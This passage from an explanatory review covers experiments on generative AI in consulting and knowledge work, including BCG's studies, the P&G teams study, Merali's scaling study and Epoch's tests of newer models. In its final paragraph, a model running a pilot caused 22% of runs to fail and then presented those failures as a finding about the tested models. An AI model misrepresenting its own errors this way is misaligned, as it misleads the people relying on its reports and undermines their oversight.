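The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Lifshitz's: asking a model to defend its answer in the same chat is a weak check. The control group reviewed this case well by working directly from the notes and the spreadsheet, so the researchers' most convincing recommendation is to check facts outside the chat. They also suggest training staff to recognise persuasive techniques, asking for neutral replies, and using separate AI "judge agents" to criticise a model's output. The experiment tested none of these remedies. A judge agent built on the same model might well miss the same detail in the interview notes.

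### What junior consultants recommended

The earliest of the three papers is about who in a firm could teach others to handle such risks. Younger staff often show their managers how to use new technology, because they do more of the hands-on work and have less invested in the old methods. *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI* (2024), another Harvard Business School working paper, argues that this may not work for generative AI. Kellogg and colleagues based the argument on interviews in July and August 2023 with 78 junior consultants who had used GPT-4 in the experiment.

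The juniors suggested ways to deal with the risks, but the researchers judged that these suggestions reflected a shallow understanding of what the technology could do. The juniors mostly wanted to change how people worked on individual projects. Experts in generative AI instead advised changing the design of the systems, and acting across the firm or with the companies that supply the technology.

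The persuasion study gives the experts some support, because questioning GPT-4 more closely is the kind of change in habits that seems to have failed on the Kleding case. But two of the study's own recommendations, training staff to spot persuasion and checking facts elsewhere, are also changes in how people work. Individual consultants can make such changes immediately, while redesigning a system takes money and authority that juniors do not have. This may partly explain why the juniors focused on single projects.

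The interviews also took place a few months after GPT-4's launch, when hardly anyone had much experience with it. Juniors described what they would recommend, but the researchers did not observe them teaching their managers. The peer-reviewed journal *Information and Organization* later published the paper, in 2025, as *Novice risk work*.

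## Do the findings hold in later experiments and with newer models?

BCG ran its second large experiment in March and April 2024, again with GPT-4. In 2023 the consultants had worked on problems in their own field, but this time BCG gave them data science tasks, which most of them could not do, to test whether ChatGPT would make up for the missing skills.

The final paper, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, lists six authors from the BCG Henderson Institute, Emma Wiles from Boston University, and Pamela Mishkin from OpenAI, so this was not a Harvard study. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2026, according to the Japanese news site ITmedia (Yamashita, 2026). An earlier working paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, disclosed that BCG was paying Wiles as a consultant while the experiment ran.

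### Data science for consultants

The researchers randomly split the consultants into two groups. One group received ChatGPT with GPT-4 and up to 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The control group spent the same time learning to use Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Everyone then had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, which the researchers chose at random from three.

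In the coding task, consultants wrote Python code to clean and merge two messy data files and pick out the top five customers. In the statistics task, they looked for the mistakes in an AI-written plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage, interpreted charts, and worked out probabilities. In the prediction task, they used records of international football matches to model how predictable each match was. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

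The scores below, from Wiles and colleagues' working paper, show how many percentage points each group fell short of the data scientists' average.

| Task | Control group | ChatGPT group | Gain with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 |

In the working paper, the authors wrote that the ChatGPT group did "just as well as the data scientists" on coding, because its margin of error reached the data scientists' average. That was too generous, because the margin also included scores well below that average. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Wiles and colleagues reject the idea that ChatGPT users matched the data scientists. They still report that users who already had some coding skills matched them on coding and statistics.

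The coding scores also include partial credit for each correct step. Only five of the 167 ChatGPT users who submitted the task got everything right by the researchers' strict definition, and nobody in the control group did. The experiment did not compare the ChatGPT users with data scientists who also had AI, though a company assigning such work today would probably give its data scientists AI too. GPT-4 Turbo, which is closely related to the model being tested, graded the open-ended answers, though a data scientist checked its grading.

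The result complicates the idea of a frontier, because whether AI helps depends on what people could have done without it, as well as on the model. BCG's data scientists and OpenAI's economic research team designed all three tasks so that GPT-4 would fail on its own, as it had on the Kleding case, but this time its users did better than the control group. This is probably because most consultants could solve the Kleding case unaided, so GPT-4's wrong answer often replaced a right one. On the coding task, by contrast, people without ChatGPT often got little further than opening the files and starting to clean them.

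A little of the 2023 problem remained. According to the BCG Henderson Institute's September 2024 article, ChatGPT was likely to misunderstand the goal of the prediction task when users pasted in the whole task, and this misled some of them.

Reports of the experiment give different numbers of participants because people dropped out. The researchers assigned 986 consultants to the two groups. Of these, 573 began, 511 finished the first task and 487 handed in both. The main analysis covers those 487. BCG's figure of 480 is probably the same number rounded down, since its article also mentions "more than 480" consultants. The two groups had similar dropout rates, and the main results held in a check for uneven dropout.

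### Did the consultants learn anything?

After the tasks, both groups answered five technical questions without using ChatGPT. For example, they had to give the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses. The ChatGPT group did no better than the control group.

A five-question test could easily miss a small gain in knowledge. The consultants had spent at most 90 minutes on each task, and BCG had not told them about the test in advance. BCG also found that people who had done the coding task scored the same as people who had not, so a single session of practice seems to have taught them little, with or without AI.

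There is also no sign that ChatGPT made anyone less skilled. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) found a similar result among 673 final-year IT apprentices at German vocational schools. Access to AI raised the apprentices' performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training, and immediately afterwards they understood the tasks no worse than apprentices without AI.

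BCG's 2024 headline was that generative AI "expands capabilities", whereas the journal title describes the upskilling as "temporary". The two are compatible, since BCG's article has a section headed "Reskilled, but Only When Augmented" and compares ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which strengthens the body only while someone wears it. An executive who read only the headline would miss this condition. It may not matter much for a consultant who always has ChatGPT, except that checking ChatGPT's work requires the knowledge that the consultant did not gain.

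"Temporary" is itself partly an inference. The consultants answered a short quiz without ChatGPT, but they did not repeat the tasks without it.

### Teams at Procter & Gamble

Lakhani's group ran its Procter & Gamble experiment between May and July 2024. Dell’Acqua and colleagues covered 776 participants in their 2025 working paper and 791 of the 826 in the journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which *Organization Science* published in June 2026. Four of the eleven authors work for Procter & Gamble.

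The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one specialist from research and development and one from the commercial side. The analysis covers 154 people working alone without AI, 155 working alone with it, 115 pairs without it and 126 pairs with it. Participants spent a day on real problems from their own business units, and the researchers promised to show the best proposals to the units' leaders.

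People working alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, research staff leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards commercial ones, while both groups made more balanced proposals with AI. AI users also reported more positive emotions. The benefit came mainly from better ideas, and AI did less to help people choose among them.

This experiment supports the result of the 2023 shoe exercise and addresses one criticism of it, because the professionals worked on their own company's problems instead of an invented one. It does not test the Kleding result, because it had no task designed to mislead GPT-4's users. It therefore cannot show whether a colleague would have caught the model's mistakes. The AI groups also received an hour of training in using the tool, so their results reflect the training as well as the AI.

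Neither of these experiments came out of the May 2024 partnership between BCG and D^3. BCG had already finished its own experiment by then, and the Procter & Gamble study has no BCG authors. The joint papers discussed earlier all use the 2023 data.

### Consulting work with newer models

Both follow-up experiments used GPT-4, so they cannot show whether the 2023 results hold with newer models. The most useful study on that question is *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) by Ali Merali, an economist at Yale. Merali gave short professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online. Some worked without AI, and the others each used one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7.

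Each year of progress in the models cut the time people needed by about 8% but did not improve the quality of their work. On analysis and writing tasks, people averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it, and the average with AI was about the same for every model. Merali also graded the models' own answers, a comparison missing from the 2023 results. The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 on their own, and the best scored above 6. People improved on the weaker models' work, but with the strongest models they scored lower than those models did alone.

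The comparison doesn't fully support Merali's conclusion that people "actively degrade" the output of strong models. Participants may have written poor prompts or left out some of the material, so they may never have seen the better answer. Merali also paid them by the task, with a bonus for a grade of 5 or more but nothing extra for grades above 5, which gave them a reason to stop early.

With the strongest models in Merali's study, people would on average have produced better work by handing in the model's own answer. This is the opposite of the Kleding problem, where consultants relied on GPT-4 too much.

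Merali found much smaller gains on tasks that involved other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants used a plain chat window with few tools, so this finding probably applies less to current models, which can operate software themselves.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested more recent models on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to planning research. It gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. These models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement.

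Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general benchmarks.

Epoch's choice of tasks lowers the scores, and a score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of Epoch's work. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing parts of the test however good they become.

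Some unevenness remains, though. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 study, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

### Which of the 2023 findings have aged?

The 2023 effect sizes are out of date. They were measured with one early model and with people most of whom had just begun using such tools.

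The claim that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers has held up fairly well, although the 2023 evidence for it was weak. In BCG's second experiment, the consultants with the least coding experience gained the most on the coding and statistics tasks, and the researchers could compare them with equally inexperienced people in the control group.

*Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 128 workers at a multinational industrial company, in which AI's effect on the spread in quality depended on the task. AI narrowed the spread on two tasks, packaging knowledge and creating it, mainly by helping weaker performers. On a third task, acquiring knowledge, it widened the spread and lowered average quality. AI saved time on all three. The 2023 experiment also found that AI helped on some work and harmed other work, but in this one the same people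 did all the tasks.

The Kleding result contains two claims. The first, that GPT-4 got this case wrong in spring 2023 and misled many consultants, applies only to that version of the model. None of the later studies described here reran the case, but the best models of late 2026 would probably solve it. The second claim is that people cannot tell in advance where a model will fail. Solving the Kleding case would not refute this, because a newer model will fail at something else, and its users still have to work out what.

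BCG tested this second claim in its 2024 experiment. After the tasks, Wiles and colleagues asked the consultants who had used ChatGPT and the control group how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven problems. It could not solve four of them, including finding the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe and splitting a $10 bill. Both groups were too optimistic, but the consultants who had just used ChatGPT rated GPT-4's chances on those four problems 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did.

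A few hours of practice seems to have made people's judgement of GPT-4 worse. But the test was narrow, since most of the seven problems had little to do with consulting, and longer experience might improve their judgement. Consultants who had overrated GPT-4 from the start still did much better work with it, though they gained slightly less than the others.

Newer models can still fail in ways that are hard to notice. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, and 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it, just as a wrong Kleding memo could read well. Epoch's staff found the mistake because they were grading the work against detailed criteria. They did not test whether a professional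 using the model in ordinary work would also have found it.
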